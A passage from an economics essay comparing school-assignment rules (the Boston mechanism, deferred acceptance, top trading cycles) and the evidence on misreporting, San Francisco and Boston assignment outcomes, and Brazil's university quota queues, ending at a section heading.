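This counts against the fear that any preference weakens effort, but it does not closely test the patronising equilibrium. UNICAMP added a fixed bonus rather than lowering its standard far enough to equalise acceptance rates. Admission remained very competitive, so a favoured applicant still had good reason to study. The university announced the policy in May 2004 and the exams began that November, which left little time to change schooling choices. Estevan and colleagues cite a study by Assunção and Ferman that found a substantial fall in the test performance of Black students in Rio de Janeiro, where quotas were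 large. A large quota is closer to the case that worried Coate and Loury, though Assunção and Ferman had to measure performance among all high school students, including those who would never have applied.

*Shifting Pathways* (Mello, Melo and Santos, 2026) follows students for longer and across the whole country. Brazil's 2012 quota law reserved places at federal universities for students from public high schools. Reserved places increased much more in some municipalities than in others, and the study compares the two groups before and after the law. Among students the law favoured, a larger increase in reserved places raised high school completion by 2.7% and participation in the national entrance exam by 5.1%. Among other students, exam participation fell by 2.6% but completion did not change. Many of them moved to private universities, and the share who finished a degree on time rose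 by 4%.

These results fit the part of Coate and Loury's model in which better prospects encourage people who previously had little chance. But students can stay in school and sit an exam without learning more. Mello and colleagues found no increase in on-time graduation among the favoured students, although many may have needed more time to graduate than the study covered. They report that earlier research on effort before university found positive, negative and null effects in different settings.

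Neither Brazilian policy tests whether a group's investment in skills feeds back into beliefs about that group, because the universities admitted people mainly on exam scores and did not base their standards on such beliefs. Employers can do this more easily, and so can a hiring algorithm that uses group membership or a close substitute for it.

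## Matching rules for school places and the case for truthful ranking

Unlike the employers in the previous section, who had to guess who was qualified, a school district that assigns places by algorithm has to ask families which schools they want. Some will give a false answer if that gets their child a better place. Three well-known matching rules (the Boston mechanism, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles) differ in whether a false answer can help.

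### Lists, priorities and seats

Each family submits a list of schools in order of preference. Each school has a fixed number of seats, called its capacity, and a priority order over students. The district sets the priorities, so only the families make choices. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes the order Boston used. Children with a guaranteed place came first, followed by those with a sibling at the school who also lived within walking distance, other siblings, other children within walking distance, and everyone else. A lottery number broke ties. At most schools, walking distance counted for only half the seats. A later section covers seats set aside for particular groups.

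A district might want the final assignment to be free of justified envy and efficient for students. Justified envy arises when a student prefers another school to their own and that school has an empty seat or admitted someone with lower priority. An assignment is efficient for students when no student could get a better place without another getting a worse one.

### The Boston mechanism

Boston used the following rule until 2005. Economists also call it immediate acceptance.

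1. Every student applies to the first school on their list. Each school gives its seats to these applicants in order of priority, and the places are final.
2. Every rejected student applies to the second school on their list. Schools with seats left fill them in the same way.
3. The process continues down the lists until every student has a place or has run out of choices.

Suppose three students all want school X most, then Y, then Z, and each school has one seat. Student 1 has the highest priority at X, and student 2 has higher priority than student 3 at Y. If everyone ranks the schools truthfully, student 1 gets X in the first round, student 2 gets Y in the second, and student 3 gets Z.

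Student 3 can do better by listing Y first. Nobody else applies to Y in the first round, so student 3 gets the seat permanently. Student 2 loses to student 1 at X, finds Y full and ends up at Z, with justified envy of student 3. Student 2 could have prevented this by also listing Y first, and would have lost nothing, since student 1 was certain to get X. But a family that does not know its rivals' priorities may give up a real chance at its favourite school by listing another school first.

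Variants of the rule have also assigned university places in China and school places in Barcelona, according to *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024).

### Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley first studied in 1962, makes every place provisional until the end.

1. Every student applies to the first school on their list. Each school holds its seats for the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest.
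2. Every rejected student applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the ones with the highest priority and rejects the rest.
3. When no school rejects anyone, the places become final.

In the example, student 3's trick now fails. Y holds its seat for student 3 in the first round, but when X rejects student 2, student 2 applies to Y and displaces student 3. Student 3 then applies to X, is rejected, and ends up at Z, as with an honest list. A student who applies to a school late has the same claim to a seat as one who listed it first, so a family loses nothing by listing its favourite first. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students and rules out justified envy. It also gives every student the best place they could get under any assignment without justified envy.

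Top trading cycles treats a high priority as something that a student can exchange.

1. Every student points to their favourite school among those with seats left, and each of these schools points to the remaining student with the highest priority there.
2. Following the arrows from student to school to student must eventually lead round in a circle. Every student in such a cycle gets a seat at the school they are pointing to and leaves.
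3. The remaining students and schools point again, until everyone has a place or has run out of choices.

In the example, student 1 and X point to each other, so student 1 gets X. Student 2 and Y then do the same, and student 3 gets Z. Pointing to Y from the start does not help student 3, because Y points to student 3 only after student 2 has left, and student 2 leaves with Y. This rule is also strategy-proof. A school that points to a student keeps doing so until that student leaves, so the student can point to the best school still available without losing the chance to attend the first one.

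### When priorities block a trade

The two strategy-proof rules produce the same assignment in that example, but they can produce different ones when students have high priority at schools that are not their first choice. Suppose that student 1 now prefers Y to X, while students 2 and 3 prefer X to Y, and all three like Z least. X gives priority to student 1, then 3, then 2. Y gives priority to student 2, then 1, then 3.

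Under deferred acceptance, student 1 first applies to Y, while students 2 and 3 apply to X, which keeps student 3. Student 2 then applies to Y and displaces student 1, who applies to X and displaces student 3. Y rejects student 3, who gets Z. Student 1 ends up at X and student 2 at Y, although each would prefer the other's school.

Letting them swap would make both better off and leave student 3 at Z. But student 3 wants X and has higher priority there than student 2, so the swap would create justified envy. The other four possible assignments also create justified envy. The only assignment without justified envy is therefore inefficient, which means no rule can always be efficient and avoid justified envy. Top trading cycles makes the swap, while deferred acceptance keeps the original assignment.

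| Rule | Strategy-proof | No justified envy if lists are honest | Efficient for students if lists are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | No | No | Yes |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Not always | Yes |

The Boston mechanism's efficiency has little practical value because it depends on families ranking schools honestly, and the mechanism gives them reasons not to.

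### Boston's decision in 2005

Boston's own guide for parents suggested "choosing less popular schools" to improve the chance of getting a first choice. A parents' group in the city's West Zone told members either to rank an undersubscribed school first or to rank a popular school first and a safe one second.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found signs of such tactics in the records for 2001–02. At Lyndon, a popular elementary school, 151 families ranked the school first and only 45 ranked it second. Lyndon had fewer seats than first-choice applicants, so ranking it second wasted a choice.

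Other families made this mistake. Among elementary applicants, 391 put two oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists and had only a lottery number at the first. Of these, 29% got none of the schools they had listed. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also took 159 unassigned elementary applicants who had listed more than one school and changed their lists one at a time. With the oversubscribed schools removed from the top, 64% would have got a school on their list. Each of them might have displaced another child, so the figure shows how much a family's tactics mattered, not how many more children the district could have satisfied.

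The problem did not show up in the district's headline statistic, which was that between 77% and 86% of students in the main entry grades got their stated first choice. This counted a family as a success even if it had given up on its favourite school in advance and listed a safer one first. Running deferred acceptance on the same elementary lists would have lowered the figure from 78% to 74%, so a reform that helped families could have looked like a failure.

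In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended a strategy-proof rule. He wrote that the most compelling reason was to let families list their true choices without hurting their chances of a place. Policymakers also gave great weight to the fairness argument that the old rule favoured families with the time and knowledge to research their chances, while a strategy-proof one "levels the playing field". The School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance that July.

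A community task force had earlier preferred top trading cycles. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues advised the committee to ask whether anybody would mind if two families traded priorities. Payzant objected that a priority based on having a sibling at a school should not be tradable. He also thought trading would be harder to explain to parents. The choice between the two rules thus depended on whether a priority is an entitlement to a particular school or just a way of rationing seats.

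Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, later formalized the fairness argument. In their model, sincere students rank schools honestly and sophisticated students choose a best response. They prove that the equilibria of the Boston mechanism are the assignments without justified envy in a modified problem, where sincere students have lower priority than sophisticated ones at every school except their own first choice. If student 2 in the first example is sincere and student 3 is sophisticated, student 3 in effect moves ahead of student 2 at Y. Sophisticated students do at least as well in the best of these equilibria as under deferred acceptance, which may explain why the leader of the West Zone parents' group spoke against the reform.

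### Could sincere families prefer the old rule?

*Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) proves that many sincere students can prefer the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance, while many others have the opposite preference. The result applies to large districts with coarse priorities, where many students tie and a lottery separates them.

To see how a sincere student could gain, suppose that three students have equal priority everywhere. Students 1 and 2 are sincere and value X at 8 points, Y at 2 and Z at 0. Student 3 is sophisticated and values X at 6, Y at 4 and Z at 0. Under deferred acceptance with a lottery, each student has an equal chance of each school, which is worth 3.3 points on average. Under the Boston mechanism, student 3 lists Y first and is certain to get it, for 4 points. Students 1 and 2 then each have an even chance of X, which is also worth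 4 points on average. All three are better off because the student who values X least does not compete for it.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an argument of this kind by Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2011) and evidence against relying on it. The argument holds only if sophisticated families judge their chances well. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman surveyed 417 families in New Haven, Connecticut, which used a version of the Boston mechanism, and found that families consistently misjudged their odds. In the researchers' models, honest ranking would serve families better unless their mistakes shrank by a third for ninth-grade places and by almost two-thirds for elementary places. The researchers tried building an app to improve families' estimates but concluded that a rule that rewards honesty made more sense. New Haven adopted such a rule for 2019–20.

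The case for strategy-proofness therefore depends partly on how badly people strategize under the alternative. It also concerns only the process of choosing schools, not whether disadvantaged children ended up in better ones. The next section examines that question in San Francisco and under Boston's later plan.

### Misreporting where honesty is the best policy

A strategy-proof rule makes it safe to rank truthfully, but people do not always do so. Researchers usually cannot tell when applicants misreport, because they do not know the applicants' true preferences. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found an exception in Israel's graduate psychology programmes, which have used a form of deferred acceptance since 2014. Some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two versions separately. The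 scholarship is prestigious and unconditional, so almost nobody should prefer the place without it.

Of 704 lists that included an unfunded place in such a programme, 137 (19.5%) ranked it above the funded version or left the funded version out. The organisers had told applicants in every email and letter to rank honestly, and had promised to keep the lists secret. The method detects only this kind of misreporting, so the true rate of misreporting among these applicants may be higher.

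Weaker applicants made the mistake more often, and those whom no programme was willing to admit were about twice as likely to make it as the others. When asked why, applicants most often said that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve them. Hassidim and colleagues also reanalysed a laboratory experiment that used a similar strategy-proof rule and assigned participants their priority at random. Participants with the lowest priority score were about three times as likely to misreport as those with the highest. Low standing thus seems to cause misreporting even when it has nothing to do with ability.

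American medical graduates get their hospital training posts through a modified version of deferred acceptance. In *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Rees-Jones surveyed students at 23 medical schools and found that 17% described their own list as not truthful and 5% gave strategic reasons. Strategic misreporting was more common among men, students with weaker academic records and applicants to competitive specialties, although Hassidim and colleagues describe the links with academic record and specialty as statistically insignificant. Surveys probably understate misreporting, since in Israel only 29 of 53 respondents who had made the scholarship mistake admitted to it.

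In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) tested how students ranked programmes instead of relying on what they said about themselves. Just after submitting their real lists, 1,714 students ranked five imaginary hospital programmes, each of which paid a different amount if it admitted them. The experiment used the same matching rule as the real match, and 23% of the students failed to rank the programmes in order of pay. Misreporting was more common among students who had been randomly assigned a low test score and among those who did worse on a reasoning test. It was also linked to overconfidence, the advice students had received and how far they trusted the hospitals to rank candidates on merit.

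Some departures from an honest list are harmless. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) explains that an applicant can leave out a school that would never admit them without changing the result. It also points out that deferred acceptance stops being strategy-proof when a district limits the length of lists. A family that can name only five schools risks ending up with none if all five are popular, so it has good reason to include a safe one. Boston's old system limited lists to five schools, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues proposed the new rules with no limit.

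### What the mistakes cost

If weaker applicants make more mistakes, a strategy-proof rule does not completely remove their disadvantage. But mistakes under deferred acceptance often do not affect the outcome. In Israel, between 3 and 10 of the 130 applicants who made the scholarship mistake lost a scholarship because of it. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) measured the effect in an experiment by replacing each untruthful list with an honest one and running the match again. About 9% of untruthful lists had changed the participant's place under deferred acceptance, compared with almost two-thirds under the Boston mechanism.

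Most such experiments use university students. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, instead recruited 324 parents in and around Colchester, England. In groups of 18, the parents competed for 18 seats at seven imaginary schools, which paid from £55 for a first choice to £2 for a last choice. Only 26% ranked honestly under deferred acceptance, although 88% of participants in the study passed the comprehension tests. Nobody got a better place by misreporting under deferred acceptance. University students in the same experiment misreported about as often as parents, but more of them made the obvious error of not putting their favourite school first when they were certain of a seat there.

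The experiment also included two rules that can violate priorities to get students better places. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance runs ordinary deferred acceptance, finalises places at schools that never rejected anyone, and runs it again for the remaining students. In the earlier example of a blocked trade, it would finalise student 3's place at Z and then give students 1 and 2 the schools they prefer. The rank-minimising rule ignores priorities and places students as high on their own lists as possible, on average.

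| Rule | Honest lists | Average rank of school if all are honest | Average rank observed | Students with justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 26% | 2.72 | 2.84 | About 15% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | 29% | 2.44 | 2.74 | 29% |
| Rank-minimising | 23% | 1.66 | 2.35 | About 50% |

Deferred acceptance left some justified envy because it prevents such envy only according to the lists people submit, which can differ from their true preferences. Misreporting also removed most of the advantage of the efficiency-adjusted version, which improved the average rank (where 1 is a first choice) by only 0.10 instead of 0.28. Freer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cerrone and colleagues (2024) in which the efficiency-adjusted version did much better, but its participants had full information and played 20 rounds, while parents usually apply once with much less information.

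Parents and students with higher reasoning scores misreported more in this experiment, the opposite of the pattern among American medical students. It is therefore unclear whether people misreport mainly because they misunderstand the rule or because they try too hard to outwit it.

### Telling people that honesty is safe

Many American districts tell families to rank schools in their true order. Germany's clearing house for medical school places, which used the Boston mechanism for some seats, instead told top applicants how they might gain by listing strategically. In *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, Hermstrüwer (2019) compared the effects of the two kinds of advice in an experiment with 235 participants. Some learned only how the matching rule worked, others received only advice on how to fill in their lists, and a third group received both.

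| Information given | Honest lists, deferred acceptance | Honest lists, Boston mechanism | Assignments without justified envy, deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 53% | 51% | 33% |
| Advice only | 85% | 33% | 100% |
| Rules and advice | 85% | 26% | 88% |

Participants who knew only the rules were about equally honest under both mechanisms, so they had evidently not worked out that honesty was safe only under deferred acceptance. Telling them plainly that misreporting could not help them was much more effective than explaining the procedure. Under the Boston mechanism, advice made people less honest but not significantly more likely to use the best strategy. It is apparently easier for a district to teach people to rank honestly than to play a complicated game well. However, many of the Israeli applicants misreported even though they had received the same kind of reassurance.

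Hermstrüwer also asked participants to rate fairness on a seven-point scale. Participants who received advice about the Boston mechanism rated its outcomes as fairer than participants who knew only the rules of deferred acceptance rated that mechanism's outcomes. Some of this difference may come from the advice itself, because the estimated gap between the mechanisms was less than half as large when both groups received only advice. Ratings of the procedures themselves did not clearly differ.

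Participants did not rate the strategy-proof procedure as fairer, which counts against the fairness argument that helped to persuade Boston. Hermstrüwer suggests that people may like feeling that they can improve their result through clever choices, and may see deferred acceptance as mechanical, an idea he links to work by Zoë Hitzig. A later section discusses her critique. However, the participants were playing for small sums, and parents who lose a school place to a better-informed family might judge the Boston mechanism more harshly.

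## What school assignment produced in San Francisco and Boston

San Francisco and Boston hoped that school choice would get disadvantaged children into better schools than those in their neighbourhoods. In both cities, these children still went to schools with lower test results than other children's schools. Making it safe to rank schools honestly does not add places at good schools or move those schools closer to anyone's home.

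### Citywide choice in San Francisco

San Francisco's neighbourhoods are heavily segregated by race, so schools that enrol only local children tend to be segregated too. The district had already tried several forms of school choice when it introduced a matching algorithm in 2011. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) reports that families could rank as many schools as they liked, anywhere in the city. Elementary schools gave priority first to siblings of their students and then to children from the areas whose schools had the lowest test scores. The district's policy aimed to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved students in the same schools, to provide equitable access to opportunities, and to be transparent at every stage.

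Robertson and colleagues call the algorithm a variant of top trading cycles, but *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) says that the district has used deferred acceptance since 2014. Both rules are strategy-proof, so families had no reason to misreport their preferences under either.

In December 2018 the Board of Education found that segregation had risen since 2011 and voted to replace the system. The algorithm may not have caused the rise, since other things may have changed over those years and the earlier systems had also allowed choice. But many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them, which suggests that families' choices were separating children who lived near each other.

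According to *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), the district's main explanation was that families' preferences were divided by race and income. A matching algorithm is designed to give families the schools they ask for. If two groups ask for different schools, giving everyone their first choice keeps the groups apart, unless the district adds a rule about the mix of students.

### What priority achieved

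Robertson and colleagues analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. About 15% came from children who had priority because they lived in an area with low test scores, and 53% of Black applicants had this priority. Of the children with priority, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. But the children with priority enrolled at schools where an average of 45.0% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% at the other children's schools.

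The priority still seems to have helped. On average, only 31.6% of third graders met the standard at the schools in these children's own neighbourhoods, so the children made up about half of the difference by going elsewhere. Around three-quarters of them enrolled outside the low-scoring areas. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that test results are only a rough guide to what a school offers, because they depend heavily on who attends.

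Transport is one likely reason more of these families didn't choose higher-scoring schools, even though they were almost certain to get their first choice. A parent without a car told the researchers that a school three blocks uphill was out of reach for a kindergartner with special needs. *Transportation Inequities and School Choice* (Valant and Lincove, 2023) found that having a car strongly affected which schools New Orleans families could choose, even though most schools there provided buses. San Francisco's African American Parent Advisory Council raised a different concern, that Black students face racism in racially diverse classrooms. Robertson and colleagues say they cannot determine from their data why preferences differed.

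Families with priority also listed fewer schools, 5.5 on average compared with 11.6 for other families. White families listed 16.5. Robertson and colleagues read this as a sign that strategic behaviour may be more common among privileged families. They also mention that a family almost certain of its first choice has little reason to research ten more schools, a simpler explanation that seems at least as good. A long list is not evidence of gaming, because an honest family with poor odds should list every school it would accept. The difference may partly reflect who had time to visit schools, which would be a real inequality, but in information rather than strategic behaviour.

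The better evidence of strategic behaviour comes from interviews with 13 parents and from 12 discussion threads on Reddit. None of the parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. People in the city call it "the lottery", and many believe it is mostly random, although chance only breaks ties between children with the same priority. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," one parent said. Another had heard from some parents that it was best to list as many schools as possible, and from others that listing only two would improve the chances of getting them. Listing only two does not help, and it is risky, because the district assigns children who get none of their choices to a school they did not list.

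Parents also found ways to compete that did not involve their lists. The district ran several assignment rounds, and unhappy families could enter again, stay on a waiting list until ten days into the school year, or repeatedly visit the enrolment office to ask for a different school. Strategy-proofness covers only the list a family submits in a given round. These efforts take time, so they favour some of the same families who did well under the old Boston mechanism.

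The interviews reveal little about the families the district most wanted to help. Robertson and colleagues recruited parents through online parenting groups and interviewed them in English. Of the 12 who described their background, none was Black, only one had a low income, and all lived in households with at least one university graduate. The application data cover a much wider range of families but don't show why those families listed the schools they did.

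### The return to neighbourhood schools

In 2020 the board approved a replacement that would divide the city into zones, each with its own set of schools. Researchers at Stanford drew maps with six or seven zones, but the zones never came into use. The Frisc reported in 2025 that the district had postponed the plan first because of the pandemic, then because of a proposal to close schools, and again while it dealt with a budget crisis and a faulty payroll system.

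By August 2026 the district's staff had concluded that zones would not be enough. SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026) lists their reasons: the district's goals conflict, assignment rules alone do little to change diversity, and even large zones could not guarantee every child a seat near home unless the district also moved some programmes. About 40% of elementary seats are in citywide or language programmes not tied to a neighbourhood. Some neighbourhoods have too few seats for the children who live there, while others have empty seats.

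On October 13, 2026, San Francisco's school board voted 5–2 to move to neighbourhood-based assignment. The plan had less support from parents than an alternative that kept more choice, according to Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*. SFUSD (2026) says the plan would guarantee every family a seat at a school near home, however late they applied, and still let them apply to citywide programmes. The board will take its final vote on April 13, 2027, and the new system would begin with children who enrol for 2028–29.

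A guaranteed seat would address the complaint that the lottery is unpredictable, and it would protect families who miss a deadline or have no time to research schools. But it could make weak local schools harder to leave. In some western neighbourhoods most families already list their local school first, while in parts of the east and southeast very few do. If the children with priority in 2017 had all attended schools in their own neighbourhoods, the average share of third graders meeting the English standard at their schools would have been about 32% instead of 45%.

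The effect on these children therefore depends on whether their local schools improve. Boehm (2026) reports in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that the district plans to invest in schools in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved, but that many families doubt this will work.

### Boston's home-based menus

Boston's 2013 reform changed which schools each family could rank and kept the matching rule largely the same. Until then the city had three zones. Families could choose any school in their own zone, any school within a mile of home, and a few citywide schools. Some children travelled as far as ten miles, and buses were expensive. The district wanted to offer "good schools, close to home".

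Under the home-based plan, each address has its own menu. The district uses test scores and students' progress to sort schools into four tiers, with Tier 1 the highest. O'Brien, Hill and Contreras (2018), in *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy*, explain that each menu contains:

- the two nearest schools in Tier 1
- the four nearest schools in Tier 1 or 2
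- the six nearest schools in Tiers 1 to 3
- every school within a mile, any school that a sibling attends, and the citywide schools.

The counts overlap, so a nearby Tier 1 school counts towards all of the first three. The plan took effect for kindergarten and sixth grade in 2014–15 and spread to other grades year by year.

Before the School Committee chose this plan, researchers at MIT simulated several options. Pathak and Shi (2013), in *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston*, used families' choices for 2012–13 to estimate how much each family would like every school. The estimate v depended on the school's general popularity, its distance from home, whether a sibling went there, and how the family's race and income compared with those of the school's students. In a model of this kind, the chance that a family ranks school j first on a menu M is

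exp(v_j) / Σ exp(v_k), summed over every school k on M.

If a school leaves the menu, the relative odds of a family choosing each remaining school stay the same. The researchers drew a complete ranking for each family, deleted the schools that a plan would not offer, kept the top ten remaining schools, and ran the assignment algorithm. They repeated this 25 times and averaged the results. This method assumes that families would choose from a new menu as they did from the old one, and that the same children would apply.

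### Forecasts and results

Shi designed the version closest to the adopted plan. The table compares the forecast for kindergartners with what O'Brien and colleagues found over the plan's first three years.

| Outcome | Simulation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to school | Walking distance falls from 2.03 to 1.23 miles | Straight-line distance fell from 1.4 to 1.15 miles |
| Neighbours at the same school | Number in the same grade within half a mile rises from 3.9 to 4.8 | Average neighbourhood sent children to 10 schools instead of 11 |
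| Integration | Modest fall in racial and economic diversity | Similar racial diversity within schools, but schools less representative of the district |
| Access to good schools | Lowest chance of any student at an acceptable top-half school rises from 19.5% to 22.4% | No group's share in any tier moved by more than 5 percentage points |

Journeys got 18% shorter, less than the 39% the researchers had predicted. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the forecast covered only children who were new to the district and had no sibling in it, while the evaluation covered all kindergartners. Half of those kindergartners had been in the system the year before, and most of that half stayed at the same school. The longest journeys shrank most, with the 75th percentile falling from 1.95 to 1.45 miles.

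*How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (Pathak and Shi, 2018) later compared this kind of forecast with what happened after the reform. The models did not consistently beat a much simpler method, mainly because the researchers wrongly predicted the characteristics of the children who would apply. With the correct applicants, the models consistently beat the simpler method, and refitting them to the new choices hardly improved them. So the assumption that families would keep choosing in the same way held up well.

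The plan did not create neighbourhood schools. Children from areas with more white and Asian residents were concentrated in a few schools, while those from areas with more Black and Latino residents were spread across many. This difference existed before 2014, and in sixth grade it grew slightly as children from areas with more Black residents became more dispersed.

### Access by neighbourhood

The home-based plan promised each family a minimum number of good schools. But two families with equally good menus can have very different chances of a place. Suppose a school with 60 seats appears on 300 menus. If every child who could choose it did so, each would have a 20% chance. If it appeared on 600 menus, the chance would be 10%. O'Brien and colleagues calculate a child's "seat shares" by dividing each school's seats by the number of menus that include it, then adding the results for all the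 schools on the child's menu.

| Part of Boston | Tier 1 schools on the average menu | Tier 1 seat shares | Attended Tier 1 | Attended Tier 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 3.3 | 0.48 | 44% | 54% |
| Allston-Brighton, Charlestown and East Boston | 3.0 | 0.49 | 32% | 58% |
| Southwest | 2.9 | 0.37 | 29% | 62% |
| Roxbury, Dorchester and Mattapan | 2.1 | 0.14 | 10% | 34% |

A kindergartner in Roxbury, Dorchester or Mattapan had almost two-thirds as many Tier 1 schools to choose from as one downtown, but less than a third as many seat shares. These neighbourhoods have few Tier 1 schools and many children, and most of their residents are Black or Latino. Across the city, Black kindergartners had 0.19 Tier 1 seat shares on average, Latino kindergartners 0.31, white kindergartners 0.40 and Asian kindergartners 0.54.

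The averages also hide differences within each part of the city. More than 80% of kindergartners in Charlestown attended Tier 1 schools, compared with 5% in Mattapan. The few from Mattapan who did so travelled more than 2.5 miles on average, while Tier 1 students across the district averaged about a mile.

These gaps predated the new plan. When O'Brien and colleagues counted Tier 1 and Tier 2 schools together, Roxbury, Dorchester and Mattapan had 0.48 seat shares under the old zones and 0.50 under the new plan. Other parts of the city had between 0.60 and 0.68 under the old zones and at least 0.72 under the new plan, so the gap may have widened. However, the researchers warn that this measure is hard to compare across the two plans.

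A mistake in carrying out the plan made matters worse in sixth grade. The district built sixth-grade menus from the nearest good schools with kindergartens and then removed the schools that had no sixth grade. More than a third of the students in Roxbury and more than half of those in Jamaica Plain and Roslindale ended up with no Tier 1 school on their menus. Nancy Hill, one of the evaluators, called the error "both surprising and avoidable" in *Measuring Access to High-Quality Schools* (Anderson, 2018). The share of Black sixth graders in Tier 4 schools rose from 13% to 22%. The error and the smaller range of schools on offer may each have contributed to this rise.

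### Distance and the supply of good schools

Laverde (2022), in *Distance to Schools and Equal Access in School Choice Systems*, examined pre-kindergarten places in Boston under the old zones. White children got places at higher-achieving schools than minority children, and the gap was no smaller than if every child had attended a neighbourhood school. Laverde then used families' lists to estimate their preferences and simulated changes to the system. According to Boston College, removing both the priority for living near a school and the limits on menus barely changed the gap. Giving minority children homes near high-achieving schools in the simulations cut it by about half.

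Most parents prefer a school near home, and some cannot manage a long journey. White families in Boston tend to live closer to high-achieving schools, so they more often find a good school nearby. A Black or Hispanic family may have to choose between a good school and a nearby one. In a model of school choice, both families report their preferences, and an algorithm that satisfies those preferences looks equally successful for each. The remaining half of the gap must have other causes, possibly including differences in what families look for in a school.

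San Francisco's results seem better than Boston's in this respect, since children with priority reached schools with clearly higher scores than the schools near their homes. San Francisco gave underserved children a strong claim to popular schools, while Boston's three-zone system gave priority to children who lived nearby. But the San Francisco comparison is a simple average, while Laverde's Boston simulations account for competition among families, so the difference between the cities may be smaller than it looks.

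It is also unclear how much a child gains by travelling to a different school. Angrist, Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2024) used the partly random assignments in Boston and New York to compare similar students who ended up at nearby and distant schools. Travel increased integration for those who chose it, but the 2022 version of the study reports little or no effect on test scores or college attendance. High scores at a distant school may partly reflect which students go there rather than how well it teaches. Differences in intake probably do not explain the whole racial gap, because another version of Laverde's paper finds that white children also got places at schools whose students made more progress.

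A district can correct some of these problems by changing its procedures. Boston counted the schools on each menu but ignored competition for them, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend taking into account. Deadlines also matter, because 53% of children who entered Boston's first round got a Tier 1 or Tier 2 school, compared with 35% in the second. Only 64% of Black and 70% of Latino kindergartners entered the first round, compared with 82% of Asian and 85% of white kindergartners. The district could hold back some seats for later rounds or do more to reach families before the first. San Francisco could have given parents clearer information and an easier way to appeal.

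These changes would distribute places at good schools more evenly, but they would not create more of them. About 47% of Boston's kindergartners attended a Tier 1 or Tier 2 school under both the old zones and the new plan. Raising the share in Roxbury, Dorchester and Mattapan from 34% to 47% would give such a place to roughly one more child in eight there and take the same number of places from children elsewhere. Many of the children who gained a place would have a longer journey to school, although the reform was intended to shorten journeys.

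Hill argues that the most direct remedy is more good schools, especially in the neighbourhoods that lack them. Laverde's study does not predict how well this would work, because families consider schools when deciding where to live. If better-off families moved near an improved school, the children it was meant to help might end up living further away.

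## Reserved places and the incentive to hide eligibility

A school or university can also help a disadvantaged group by reserving places for it. San Francisco gave children from low-scoring areas an early claim to every elementary seat, whereas a reserve gives a group first claim to only some seats. How many members of the group get in depends on the size of the reserve, who may compete for which seats, and the order in which the school fills them. In Brazil, the limits on who could compete for which seats meant that universities could turn away some of the people lawmakers wanted to help. In Boston, the order in which schools filled their seats nearly cancelled the effect of reserving half of them.

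In ordinary deferred acceptance, a school uses one priority order for all its seats. When some seats are reserved for a group, the school ranks members of that group above everyone else for those seats and ignores membership for the open ones. Exam scores or lottery numbers determine the rest of each ranking. Whenever the school has to choose among applicants, it fills its seats one at a time, giving each to the highest-ranked applicant for that seat who does not yet have one. An applicant who qualifies for both kinds of seat therefore gets whichever the school fills first.

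### Brazil's separate queues

Aygün and Bó (2020), in *College Admission with Multidimensional Privileges*, describe how Brazil's 2012 quota law worked. Half the seats in each programme at a federal university went to applicants from public high schools. Half of those seats were for low-income families, and within each half a share was for Black, mixed-race and indigenous applicants, in proportion to the state's population. A programme with 80 seats, in a state where these minorities make up 25% of the population, would have 40 open seats and the following reserved ones:

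- 5 for public-school applicants who are both poor and from a minority
- 15 for other poor public-school applicants
- 5 for other public-school applicants from a minority
- 15 for the remaining public-school applicants.

Each kind of seat had its own queue. Applicants who claimed all three disadvantages competed only with one another, even though they also qualified for the other seats.

Suppose a programme has eight seats and half the state's population belongs to a minority. (The scores are invented.)

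| Claims required | Seats | Scores of applicants | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public school, low income, minority | 1 | 720, 700 | 720 |
| Public school, low income | 1 | 680 | 680 |
| Public school, minority | 1 | 670 | 670 |
| Public school | 1 | 660 | 660 |
| None (open) | 4 | 760, 750, 740, 730 | 730 |

The programme rejects the applicant with 700 points and admits three people with lower scores and fewer disadvantages. If the rejected applicant had not disclosed belonging to a minority, they would have won the seat whose cut-off was 680. The person who lost that seat could then have done better by hiding a low income and applying for the public-school seat instead.

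Sisu, the national admission system, published provisional cut-offs each day during enrolment and let applicants change their programme or category until the last day, as Figueiredo (2024) explains in *Efeitos da concorrência concomitante e separada no acesso à educação superior pública*. Applicants with the time and confidence to follow the cut-offs could gain at the expense of those who told the truth, much as sophisticated families did under the old Boston mechanism.

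None of this would happen if applicants with more disadvantages always had lower scores, because the cut-off would then fall with each additional claim. Aygün and Bó suggest that the law's designers assumed something like this. That assumption may be true of the whole population but false among the applicants to a particular programme.

### How often the cut-offs were out of order

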